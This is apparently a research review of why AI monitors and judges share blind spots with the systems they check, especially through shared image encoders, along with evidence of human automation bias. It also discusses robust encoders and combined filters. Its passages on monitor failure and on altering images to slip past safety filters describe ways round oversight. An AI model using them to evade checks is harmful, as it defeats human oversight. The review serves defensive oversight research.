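Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which claims are false, and a developer who knew that would not need a checker. Gorbett and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound on false agreement that needs no labels.

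The researchers give each model two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both has accepted a false claim, and this can be detected without doing the arithmetic. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The researchers call the fraction of claim pairs on which this happens the consistency floor, because the rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

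Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, but the floor is only 6%. In the other four pairs, both models accept the false claim, "larger", and reject the true one, "smaller". No analysis of the answers alone could reveal this error, because the answers are consistent and would be identical if "larger" were true.

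The floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement between models' answers, depending on the dataset. Much of this was due to the models' tendency to say yes, which leads them to accept both claims. Correcting for that tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%. For probes, the floor accounted for 5% to 77%. A model that has learned to answer consistently rarely contradicts itself, so the floor can fall almost to zero while false agreement stays high.

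The same weakness would affect a check on photographs. Two models might share an encoder that discards the direction a dog is facing, and both answer "left" for every dog. They would accept "the dog faces left" and reject "the dog faces right", so the floor would be zero even though both are wrong about every right-facing dog. Testing them on a mirrored copy of each photograph would reveal the problem. "The dog faces left" must be true of exactly one of the two images, so if both models accept it for both images, they share an error.

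Gorbett and colleagues also tried to identify which of the jointly accepted claims were false. One simple method ranks the claims by how close the less confident probe came to rejecting them. Among the 10% of claims closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. More elaborate detectors did no better when they read both models' activity than when they read only the better model's, which suggests that shared errors produce no distinctive pattern across the two models.

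### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

As models improve, they make fewer errors, which reduces false agreement. But part of that benefit would be lost if the remaining errors became more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they are becoming more alike.

Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. They therefore have the same result on 82% of questions by chance, and this figure rises with accuracy. Goel and colleagues correct for this with

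similarity = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, *a* is the chance that the models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the average probabilities that they give to the right answer, and there are *n* options, then

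*e* = *q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) / (*n* − 1).

For two models with *q* = 0.8 and four options, *e* is about 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.80, their similarity is about 0.42. A similarity of 0 means that two models agree no more often than unrelated models would. Unlike a correlation between errors, this measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

The researchers applied it to 130 models from a public leaderboard, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models were more similar to one another on both sets of questions. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the trend may have changed since.

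Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure. Across 349 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. The rate was higher for models with the same developer or architecture and, after controlling for those factors, for more accurate models. Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

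*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* reanalysed the same kind of data with a method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Allowing for difficulty turned some strongly positive correlations slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty as an explanation, but found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

The reanalysis estimates difficulty from the models' answers, so if all the models share a flaw, the questions that expose it look hard. The researchers demonstrate this weakness themselves. When they included only OpenAI's models, the errors seemed unrelated, and the correlation appeared once they added models from other developers. In a larger collection of 451 mostly open models, some of the shared behaviour followed developers and model families, which question difficulty would not explain.

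If two checkers both accept a false claim, the error gets through whether the claim was hard to judge or the checkers share a flaw. The cause matters when choosing a fix, because replacing one checker is more likely to help if the two share a flaw that other models lack.

Similarity also affects how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 models, and each judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

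### Larger panels and forecasts

Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard estimate is that they are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges would be equivalent to 2.1 independent judges, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine real judges from seven families, which assessed how pairs of sentences were related. They were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

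Models seem to share even more of their errors in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. However, this correlation can be high even when the forecasts are unrelated, because Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models. If two forecasters always said roughly 50%, with small unrelated variations, their errors would have a correlation close to 1.

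### Measurements on image models

These language models judged text, so an image encoder cannot have caused their shared errors. The results show that shared errors are common even without a shared encoder, but not how much a shared encoder would add.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) reports the closest measurement for vision-language models. It calculates how strongly the results of 17 models from eight families were correlated on individual questions, and how many independent models the group was equivalent to.

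| Type of question | Correlation within families | Correlation across families | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2.9 |
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 0.59 | 0.46 | 3.6 |
| Questions about objects and their relations (GQA) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 2.5 |

If two models each get 20% of questions wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 4% of questions. The formula gives 12.5% for a correlation of 0.53 and 14.7% for 0.67. Changing families therefore removes only a small part of the overlap, much as it did for text. The rate of false agreement would be lower than these figures, because two models can give different wrong answers.

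When the 17 models voted, the best model was right but lost the vote on 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Five of the models belonged to the Qwen2.5-VL family, so their shared errors had a large effect on the vote. On the general questions, a vote among eight models, one per family, was almost as accurate as a vote among all 17 (86.63% against 86.70%).

Errors may be more independent across model families on other tasks. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on college-level questions with images, error correlations are high between models with the same architecture but low between those with different architectures. The two studies used different models and questions, so it is hard to tell which result is more typical.

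Limited evidence also suggests that probes on image models are no more independent than probes on text models. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a committee of models that marks the false parts of image descriptions. The committee generally did better than any of its members, so correlated checkers can still be worth combining. But adding probes didn't improve the committee overall, because their errors were too similar to the existing members' errors.

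None of this evidence isolates the effect of the encoder, because models in the same family usually also share a language model and training data, and families do not always correspond to encoders. In Bugaud's study, for example, LLaVA-NeXT uses CLIP, but LLaVA-OneVision, from the same family, uses a version of SigLIP, as does Idefics3, from a different family. Regrouping the existing answers by encoder would be an easy first test, though models with the same encoder would still differ in many other ways.

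Similar design alone may also produce similar errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of image classifier on the same 2,000 photographs. Two small convolutional networks that shared no weights made strongly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of the other classifiers.

### An experiment to isolate the encoder

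To find out how much a shared encoder contributes to shared errors, researchers would have to change the encoder and keep everything else the same. Suitable models already exist. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) compares two Prismatic vision-language models, one using SigLIP and the other DINOv2, that have the same language model, connector design and training procedure. That study investigated which visual information the language model can use, but the same approach would work for shared errors.

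1. Train two systems to judge claims about photographs, one with a frozen SigLIP encoder and one with a frozen DINOv2 encoder.
2. Train two monitors in the same way, again one with each encoder, but use different training examples from those used for the systems.
3. Give all four models the same claims. Include photographs that only SigLIP confuses, photographs that only DINOv2 confuses, and ordinary photographs.
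4. Compare false agreement in the two system-monitor pairs that share an encoder with false agreement in the two that do not.

Each system and each monitor appears once in each group, so differences in accuracy would largely cancel out. This matters because the Prismatic study found that the language model made better use of SigLIP's features than of DINOv2's. Training the models on separate examples should also make them less alike than the networks Choi and colleagues compared.

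If sharing an encoder causes shared errors, the gap between the groups should be largest on photographs that the shared encoder confuses, and it should shrink or disappear when the models receive the missing detail in words. If neither happens, something else is probably responsible for the gap.

An experiment would need about 1,500 false claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false-agreement rates of 5% and 3% at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, since individual pairs of models can differ widely.

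A further version should have the monitors check the systems' own answers instead of a fixed list of claims. Gorbett and colleagues did not test that setting, but they note that errors may be more strongly correlated in it.

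## AI judges of images and the people who rely on them

The four AI judges that Khan and colleagues tested for missed mistakes were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B.

### How often the judges miss errors

The researchers started with 600 tasks in which a model writes about an image and 750 in which it generates one. Google's Gemini models produced a good output for each task and then made altered copies, which human annotators checked. The alterations came in 40 kinds, such as calling a dalmatian a labrador or drawing a shadow that points towards the light. Of the 4,089 altered outputs, 3,097 contained an error. The other 992 had a change that should not affect the grade, such as a paraphrase.

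The judges worked in three formats, each with its own definition of a missed error. When a judge scored one output at a time, it missed the error if it gave the altered output the same score as the original. When a judge chose between the two, it missed the error if it didn't prefer the original. When a judge scored the altered output with the original as a reference, it missed the error if it gave a perfect score. The table shows the range across the four judges and several wordings of the instructions.

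| Format | Errors missed in text about images | Errors missed in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring one output at a time | 25% to 48% | 32% to 56% |
| Choosing between two outputs | 12% to 23% | 18% to 36% |
| Scoring against a reference | 15% to 22% | 22% to 30% |

The judges generally missed fewer errors when asked to rate separate qualities, such as whether the image supports each claim. More reasoning did not consistently help. Gemini missed the fewest errors when choosing between two outputs, though it may have had an advantage because Gemini models had produced all the outputs.

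The results for harmless changes suggest that these figures overstate how well the judges detect errors. With the simplest instructions, Gemini's score changed for 68% of the real errors in text about images, but also for 57% of the harmless changes. This measure ignores whether a score rose or fell, so real errors may still have lowered scores more often. When choosing between two texts that differed only by a harmless change, the judges treated them as equivalent only 12% to 23% of the time. Some cases where the judges appeared to catch an error may therefore reflect a general preference for one version over another.

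When the judges scored one text at a time, they most often missed errors in details, such as object, colour or position, and wrong interpretations, such as a sari in place of a kimono. In generated images, they had the most trouble with violations of physics and common sense, and the least with clashing styles and incomplete scenes.

### Whether the judges saw the errors

A judge may detect an error and still not lower the score. To check for this, Khan and colleagues had another model search the Gemini judge's explanations of its scores for any mention of a mistake. The search revealed only slightly more errors than the scores did, mostly when the judge had scored one output at a time. So the judge sometimes detected an error without penalising it, but that accounts for a small part of the misses.

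The test separates noticing from scoring, but it cannot show whether the unnoticed errors were representation failures or utilisation failures. Some of them, such as a contradiction within a caption, can be detected without looking at the image.

Gemini missed 21.7% of errors and Qwen missed 27.8% when the reference image differed from the altered image only in the error. These rates fell to 16.5% and 17.3% with a new reference that also fitted the instructions but looked different. The encoder may contribute to this difference by representing near-identical images with almost the same numbers, but the judges could also simply be rewarding overall resemblance.

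### What a human overseer can still catch

When an AI screener inspects images for defects, flagging some images and clearing the rest, the mistakes a human overseer can catch depend on what the overseer sees.

| What the person sees | When the AI has a blind spot | When an invisible change alters the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every original image | Can see the defect that the AI missed | Can correct a visibly wrong verdict, but cannot see what caused it |
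| Only the images that the AI flags | Never sees a defect that the AI cleared | Can reject a false alarm, but never sees an image that the AI wrongly cleared |
| Only the AI's description | Can catch the mistake only if the description clashes with itself or with other information | The same |

Viewing every original image gives the most protection, but it does not reveal the screener's over-sensitivity to changes people cannot see. If such a change makes the screener clear a picture of a cracked pipe, a person who views the picture can reject the pipe but cannot tell which other images are at risk.

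A person who sees only the images a screener flags can correct its false alarms but not its misses. They may also get a misleading impression of the screener, because they never see the images it didn't flag.

### Why a random audit may find nothing

One safeguard is to have someone check a random sample of the images that the AI cleared, but this may reveal little. In an example with invented figures, 100 of 10,000 images have a defect. The AI catches 90% of the 80 ordinary defects but only 10% of the 20 in its blind spot, and it raises no false alarms.

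| | Defects | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| In the blind spot | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 26 |

The screener flags 74 images and clears 9,926, of which 26 have a defect. A random audit of 100 cleared images will find about 0.26 defects on average (100 × 26 / 9,926), and about 77% of such audits will find none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one blind-spot defect, the auditor would need to check about 1,500 images. An audit aimed at a suspected blind spot could need far fewer.

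These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every defect. Wolfe, of Harvard Medical School, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Screening makes defects rarer in this example, reducing the share of defective images from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 380.

The usual summary figures make the screener look better than it is. It correctly classifies 99.74% of the images, mainly because most have no defect. The overall catch rate of 74% is more informative, but it mostly reflects the ordinary defects. If only five of the 100 defects fell in the blind spot, the overall rate would rise to 86%, although the screener would still miss nine in ten blind-spot defects.

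The way a developer collects test images can make this worse. Suppose the developer builds a test set from defects the screener has already caught. Of those 74 defects, 72 are ordinary, so the screener would catch about 88% of defects in new images with the same mix. The test set leaves out the 18 defects that would have revealed the problem, because the screener missed them.

### Radiologists who see every image

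Even a person who views every original image may fail to catch what the AI missed. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with ten people who read mammograms for England's public breast-screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, reread them with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

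The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They did better with the AI on healthy cases where it raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI, but only two did when the AI showed them three false prompts.

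The readers may have treated the absence of a prompt as a sign that an area was safe. Eye tracking showed that on cancers the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a small change compared with the fall in detection. They may instead have become less willing to call anyone back in the second round, which would reduce both detection and false alarms. However, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that their visual search changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, which a general change in willingness would not explain.

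Narrower attention is often useful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI help looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and were more accurate. But narrower attention becomes a problem when the cancer is in an area the AI did not mark.

In a second experiment, a team led by Filippo Pesapane gave six radiologists 200 mammograms with AI ratings, 30% of which the team had deliberately made wrong by moving them up or down one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports that the radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it only after a first reading, they changed a correct decision to match it in 33.9% of cases.

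Heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates. But the radiologists always used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, after reading the same mammograms twice. The heatmaps may also have helped by exposing the planted errors, since they could conflict with the altered rating if they came from the unaltered AI. When an encoder has dropped a detail, there is no such conflict for a heatmap to show.

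### When people correct the AI

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging result in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms that already carried marks from a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist. When the first reader was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. Telling the second readers who had made the marks raised their correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%.

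Most of the advantage came from rejecting the AI's false alarms. Counting AI and human first readers together, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%). They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. The second readers did not view the images without marks, so the study cannot show whether they would have found more of the 52 on their own. One of the researchers works for the company that sells the AI.

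Experience may help people resist false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. Of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the AI. But Taib and colleagues also tested experienced readers, and they missed more cancers when the AI gave no warning.

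*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence. This mistake matters most when both have missed the same thing, because the radiologist then takes the AI's agreement as further evidence for a wrong conclusion.

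### The effect in routine screening

The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases that Taib and colleagues used, far more often than it would be in routine screening. The experiments therefore show how people respond to the AI's mistakes but not whether its help does more harm than good.

A Swedish trial addressed the second question by randomly assigning 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening, in which the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*), so a person still saw every image.

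The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result and before the next screening. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. This established that AI support was not worse than standard screening by this measure. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI support also detected 29% more cancers and reduced the reading workload by 44%. People may repeat some of an AI's misses and still do better overall, because its help on other cases outweighs those misses. The interval cancer rate does not show how many of the AI's misses the radiologists would have caught without it.

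### Inspecting images from video games

Similar effects appear outside medicine. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Xu and Pan (2025) asked 276 people to find visual defects in screenshots, such as missing textures or objects passing through walls. Each person judged 40 screenshots, half of which came with a description and a verdict from GPT-4o. The table shows the share of available points people earned when they had neither the game's design documents nor explanations of possible defects.

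| Screenshots | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.3% | 62.7% |
| AI failed to detect a real defect | 34.8% | 24.6% |
| AI described the scene correctly but misjudged the defect | 37.0% | 51.7% |
| AI got both the description and the verdict wrong | 30.6% | 9.8% |

The AI helped overall, but when it missed a defect, people with its help did worse than people without it. A correct description seems to have helped people overrule a wrong verdict. An encoder blind spot could remove that advantage, because the description and the verdict would lack the same detail. The comparison is not exact because the screenshots differed between conditions, and participants spent only about nine seconds on each.

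Evidence from content moderation is more limited. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment that planted AI errors while people reported illegal posts. For example, the AI might suggest the wrong provision of German law, but one close to the correct provision. The experiment tests whether people notice a wrong legal category, not whether they notice something in an image that the AI missed.

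### People who see only what the AI flags

A Spanish trial with 31,301 women applied two reading strategies to the same mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. In the other, mammograms the AI rated low-risk counted as normal without any human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

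The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Of these, 54 were found only with the AI strategy and 24 only with standard reading, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. That makes 228 for the AI strategy and 198 for standard reading. But the AI had classified 11 of the cancers it missed as low risk, so no radiologist using that strategy saw them.

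The researchers knew about those 11 cancers because other radiologists had read the same mammograms in the standard way. In ordinary use, there would be no parallel reading, and the cancers would have gone undetected until they caused symptoms or a later screening found them. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis exams, which combine X-rays from several angles. The AI may be weak on such exams, or many of the women may simply have had them.

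### People who read only the AI's description

Blind people who use AI to describe images have to judge the descriptions without seeing the images. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind or low-vision people to point out unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images. Participants heard a single description for some images and, for others, a combined version that showed where nine descriptions, three from each of three models, agreed and disagreed.

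Participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image when they read a single description and 2.62 when they read the combined version. Over the same number of readings, the number of incorrect claims they flagged rose from 7 to 63. Part of the increase may be because the combined version contained more claims, and so more mistakes to find. Participants also flagged some correct claims because only some of the descriptions included them.

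The wording of a single description was a poor guide to its accuracy. One participant considered a description very reliable because it avoided words like "perhaps", although that image was among those described with the most factual errors. A sighted manager who reads an AI summary without opening the image has similarly little basis for judging the summary's accuracy.

Comparing descriptions can reveal an error only when the descriptions differ. With the combined version, 112 of the 118 flags relied on an inconsistency between descriptions. If all three models miss the same detail, which is plausible given how often models share errors, their descriptions will agree and the reader will have no reason to doubt them.

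## Ways to reduce shared blind spots

A system and its monitor are less likely to miss the same detail in an image if they receive different information about it, or if their shared encoder passes on more of that information. Developers can add a second encoder, train the encoder to resist small changes to its input, let the monitor read more of the encoder's output, or do without a separate encoder. Researchers have tested all four approaches, but mostly by measuring how well one model performs, not how often a system and its monitor fail together.

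### Mixing CLIP and DINOv2

A second encoder helps only if it captures information that the first one misses. The toy encoder outputs (*a* + *b*, *b* + *c*), so it gives (9, 7) for both (5, 4, 3) and (7, 2, 5). A second encoder that outputs *a* − *c* would add nothing, because *a* − *c* is the difference between the first encoder's two outputs and equals 2 for both images. One that outputs *a* + *c* would distinguish them, giving 8 for the first image and 12 for the second. With all three sums, a monitor could work out every pixel.

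*Eyes Wide Shut?* tested two ways of combining CLIP and DINOv2 in the vision-language model LLaVA. In the additive version, the model receives a weighted sum of the two encoders' patch tokens. The table shows how the result depends on DINOv2's share of the sum.

| DINOv2's share | MMVP pairs correct | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 50% | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7% | 75.8 |
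| 87.5% | 16.5% | 69.3 |
| 100% | 13.4% | 68.5 |

The best mixture more than tripled the MMVP score, although 18.7% is still below the 25% expected from guessing. It also lowered the instruction-following score by six points, and larger shares of DINOv2 lowered it far more. Adding the tokens together loses information, because different pairs can have the same sum.

The interleaved version avoids this loss. Each encoder has its own connector, and the language model receives CLIP and DINOv2 tokens alternately, in their original spatial order. Interleaving raised LLaVA's MMVP score from 5.5% to 16.7% without reducing its instruction-following score. It also doubled the number of visual tokens from 256 to 512, but the extra tokens alone do not explain the gain, since a CLIP-only version with 576 tokens scored 6.0%. For the stronger LLaVA-1.5, the MMVP score rose only from 24.7% to 28.0%, a gain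 of five pairs out of 150, and the instruction-following score fell by two points.

MMVP favours DINOv2 because the researchers used it as the reference encoder when choosing the pairs. Adding DINOv2 might not help at all on pairs that it confuses. However, the researchers report similar improvements with MAE and MoCo v3, two other encoders that were trained without captions and were not used to select the pairs.

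### Which encoders differ enough to help

Newer encoders trained with captions still seem to complement those trained without them. Deria, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CoME-VL*, combined SigLIP 2 with DINOv3 and compared the result with Molmo, a single-encoder model. Object-counting accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.8%, and accuracy at pointing to within five pixels of a target rose from 68.9% to 75.9%. *CoME-VL* reports that DINOv3's attention tends to cover whole objects, while SigLIP 2's concentrates on the parts that help to identify them. The method merges the two encoders' outputs before they reach the language model, which avoids the extra tokens that interleaving would add. But it also draws on many layers of each encoder, so the second encoder may not account for all of the improvement.

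Adding still more encoders often achieves little. In *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) replaced some encoders' outputs with zeros in trained models that had several encoders. Eagle-X5, which has five encoders, kept 96% of its average accuracy with two. A version built with two encoders took about a third less time to train, and using two encoders shortened response time by about a fifth.

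Adding an encoder can even make a model worse. Cambrian-1 8B combines DINOv2 with three encoders trained on captions: CLIP, SigLIP and a version of ConvNeXt. Removing SigLIP raised the model's score on tests of visual detail from 56.7% to 65.8%. By contrast, removing either of DeepSeek-VL's two encoders lowered its overall accuracy by about a fifth. Those encoders are SigLIP and Meta's SAM, which was trained to outline objects. These results suggest that encoders trained for different tasks complement each other better than several encoders trained on captions.

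Replacing an output with zeros can exaggerate an encoder's importance, though, because the model never saw such input in training. When zeros replaced the outputs of three of the four encoders in another Eagle model, accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 66.3% to 10.7%. When Wang and colleagues used average values instead, accuracy fell only to 66.0%. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from the unfamiliar zeros, and the same could be true of DeepSeek-VL.

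Average accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing an encoder for a monitor. An encoder that barely changes average accuracy may still be the only one that captures a rare but decisive detail. A developer would learn more by testing candidates on pairs of images that the system's encoder confuses. Picking a monitor from another model family may achieve little, as was the case with language models that judge text.

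### Inside the system or reserved for the monitor

A developer with a second encoder can build it into the system or reserve it for the monitor. Suppose encoder A misses the decisive detail in 100 of 1,000 images, and encoder B misses it in 100, 20 of which A also misses. Suppose also that the system and the monitor use every detail they receive.

| System's encoders | Monitor's encoders | Images where the system lacks the detail | Of these, images where the monitor has it |
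|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 100 | 0 |
| A and B | A and B | 20 | 0 |
| A | B | 100 | 80 |

The second and third arrangements leave the same 20 images that neither the system nor the monitor can judge. The second looks better, because the system gets 80 more images right instead of relying on the monitor to catch its mistakes. In the third, the monitor also misses detail in 80 images that the system can judge, so it may raise false alarms.

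The argument for reserving an encoder for the monitor depends on a fact missing from this example, that real models do not use every detail they receive. A system and monitor that mix their encoders in the same way may neglect the same detail. If the monitor has its own encoder, its disagreements with the system can alert the developer to problems that nobody anticipated. Someone who alters an image to fool the system's encoder would also have to fool the monitor's.

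Mixing CLIP or SigLIP 2 with DINO encoders improved a system's own answers, but the experiments did not measure how many of the system's errors a monitor with a separate encoder would catch.

### Encoders trained to resist small changes

Using several encoders does not alone protect a monitor against invisible changes. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the similarity measure DreamSim that combines three encoders. Given a reference image and two others, it picked the one that people considered more similar to the reference 96.2% of the time. After the researchers changed each colour value in the reference by at most 4 levels out of 255, it picked that image only 0.5% of the time.

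Their remedy is to train CLIP itself to resist such changes. One method, called FARE, searches for the small change δ to an image *x* that most increases

‖φ₀(*x*) − φ(*x* + δ)‖²,

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the one in training. It then adjusts φ to make this distance smaller. The new encoder learns to give the altered image nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. Because its embeddings stay close to the original ones, a developer can put it in place of CLIP in an existing model.

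Croce and colleagues tested the robust encoder as a measure of similarity and as a content filter. The filter compares an image with 1,500 labelled images and gives it the label of the most similar one. The attacks on the filter changed each colour value by up to 8 levels.

| Test | Images | Ordinary CLIP | Robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with people about similarity | Unaltered | 87.2% | 90.6% |
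| | Altered | 0.0% | 74.3% |
| Recognises unsafe images | Unaltered | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| | Altered to pass as safe | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| Recognises safe images | Unaltered | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| | Altered to pass as unsafe | 1.0% | 50.6% |

The improvement on unaltered images suggests that this training may reduce some blind spots as well as over-sensitivity, because the similarity test includes differences in pose, perspective and the number of objects. A small experiment much like the search for metamers also suggests this. The researchers adjusted a grey image until its embedding resembled that of a photograph. The result looked like noise with ordinary CLIP but showed recognisable content with robust CLIP.

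The researchers also tested a second encoder on the monitor's side. The LAION detector is a small classifier on top of ordinary CLIP, which the organisation LAION used to filter a large public image collection. The researchers combined this detector with a filter based on robust CLIP and rejected an image if either one classified it as unsafe.

| Filter | Unsafe images caught, unaltered | Unsafe images caught, altered | Safe images wrongly rejected, unaltered |
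|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 1.8% |
| Robust CLIP filter | 98.4% | 82.8% | 7.8% |
| Both | 99.8% | 91.0% | 10.4% |

The 91.0% is the share of images on which at least one filter withstood an attack designed for it. This figure is for an attacker who knows the encoders but not the classifier or the labelled images. An attacker with full knowledge of the LAION detector can defeat it every time, and the combination would then be only as strong as the robust filter.

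The combined filter gives extra protection but raises many more false alarms. It would wrongly reject 1,040 out of 10,000 safe images, compared with 180 for the LAION detector alone. It also passed only 9.3% of safe images that the researchers had altered to look unsafe to the filters, so an attacker could overwhelm human reviewers with harmless pictures.

An encoder that resists tiny changes to an image can still be unreliable on other difficult images. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 models on photographs that had misled older classifiers, objects with misleading words attached, and generated pictures of animals in odd scenes. Robust CLIP generally did worse than ordinary CLIP, identifying only 34.2% of the difficult photographs and 31.6% of the objects with misleading words. SigLIP 2 did best overall. Given the trade-off between sensitivity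 and invariance, a developer who switches to a robust encoder should check that it still detects visible differences.

Further tuning can also undo some of the benefit. When Croce and colleagues trained robust CLIP on human judgements of similarity, its agreement with people rose to 95.3%. But the share of unaltered unsafe images it recognised as a filter fell from 92.2% to 85.0%.

### Patch tokens and earlier layers

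A monitor can recover details missing from the pooled embedding, such as left-right position in CLIP, by reading the encoder's patch tokens instead. This requires no new encoder, but the monitor must process hundreds of times as many numbers, and a simple classifier may need many more labelled examples to learn which of them matter.

A pooled embedding sometimes contains a useful difference that barely affects the similarity score. Yang and colleagues compared 70 encoders and rescaled the embeddings so that a few highly variable directions no longer dominated the score. This raised the rank correlation between their pooled score and the finished models' performance from 0.19 to 0.78. Comparing patch tokens as well raised it to 0.85. A monitor might therefore get some of the benefit from rescaling alone, though the researchers were predicting model performance, not looking for blind spots.

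Earlier layers can contain finer detail, but it may be harder to use. Later layers organise an image into objects and parts, which a simple probe can read more easily. A monitor could use both by combining several layers, as Deria and colleagues' model does, but this takes more memory and computation. It also doesn't help if the detail is already missing from the earliest layer the monitor can read, for example because resizing removed it.

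### Models without a separate encoder

Some developers have removed the separate encoder. Google replaced the vision encoder in Gemma 4 12B with a single matrix multiplication, information about each image patch's position, and some rescaling, according to its *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. It did this to reduce delays and memory use, not blind spots.

Zhou and colleagues recovered 42 of 48 short codes from Gemma 4's visual tokens but none from InternVL's. They found the same contrast in other models, recovering 46 codes from Adept's encoder-free model Fuyu and none from Qwen3-VL or LLaVA-1.5, which have encoders.

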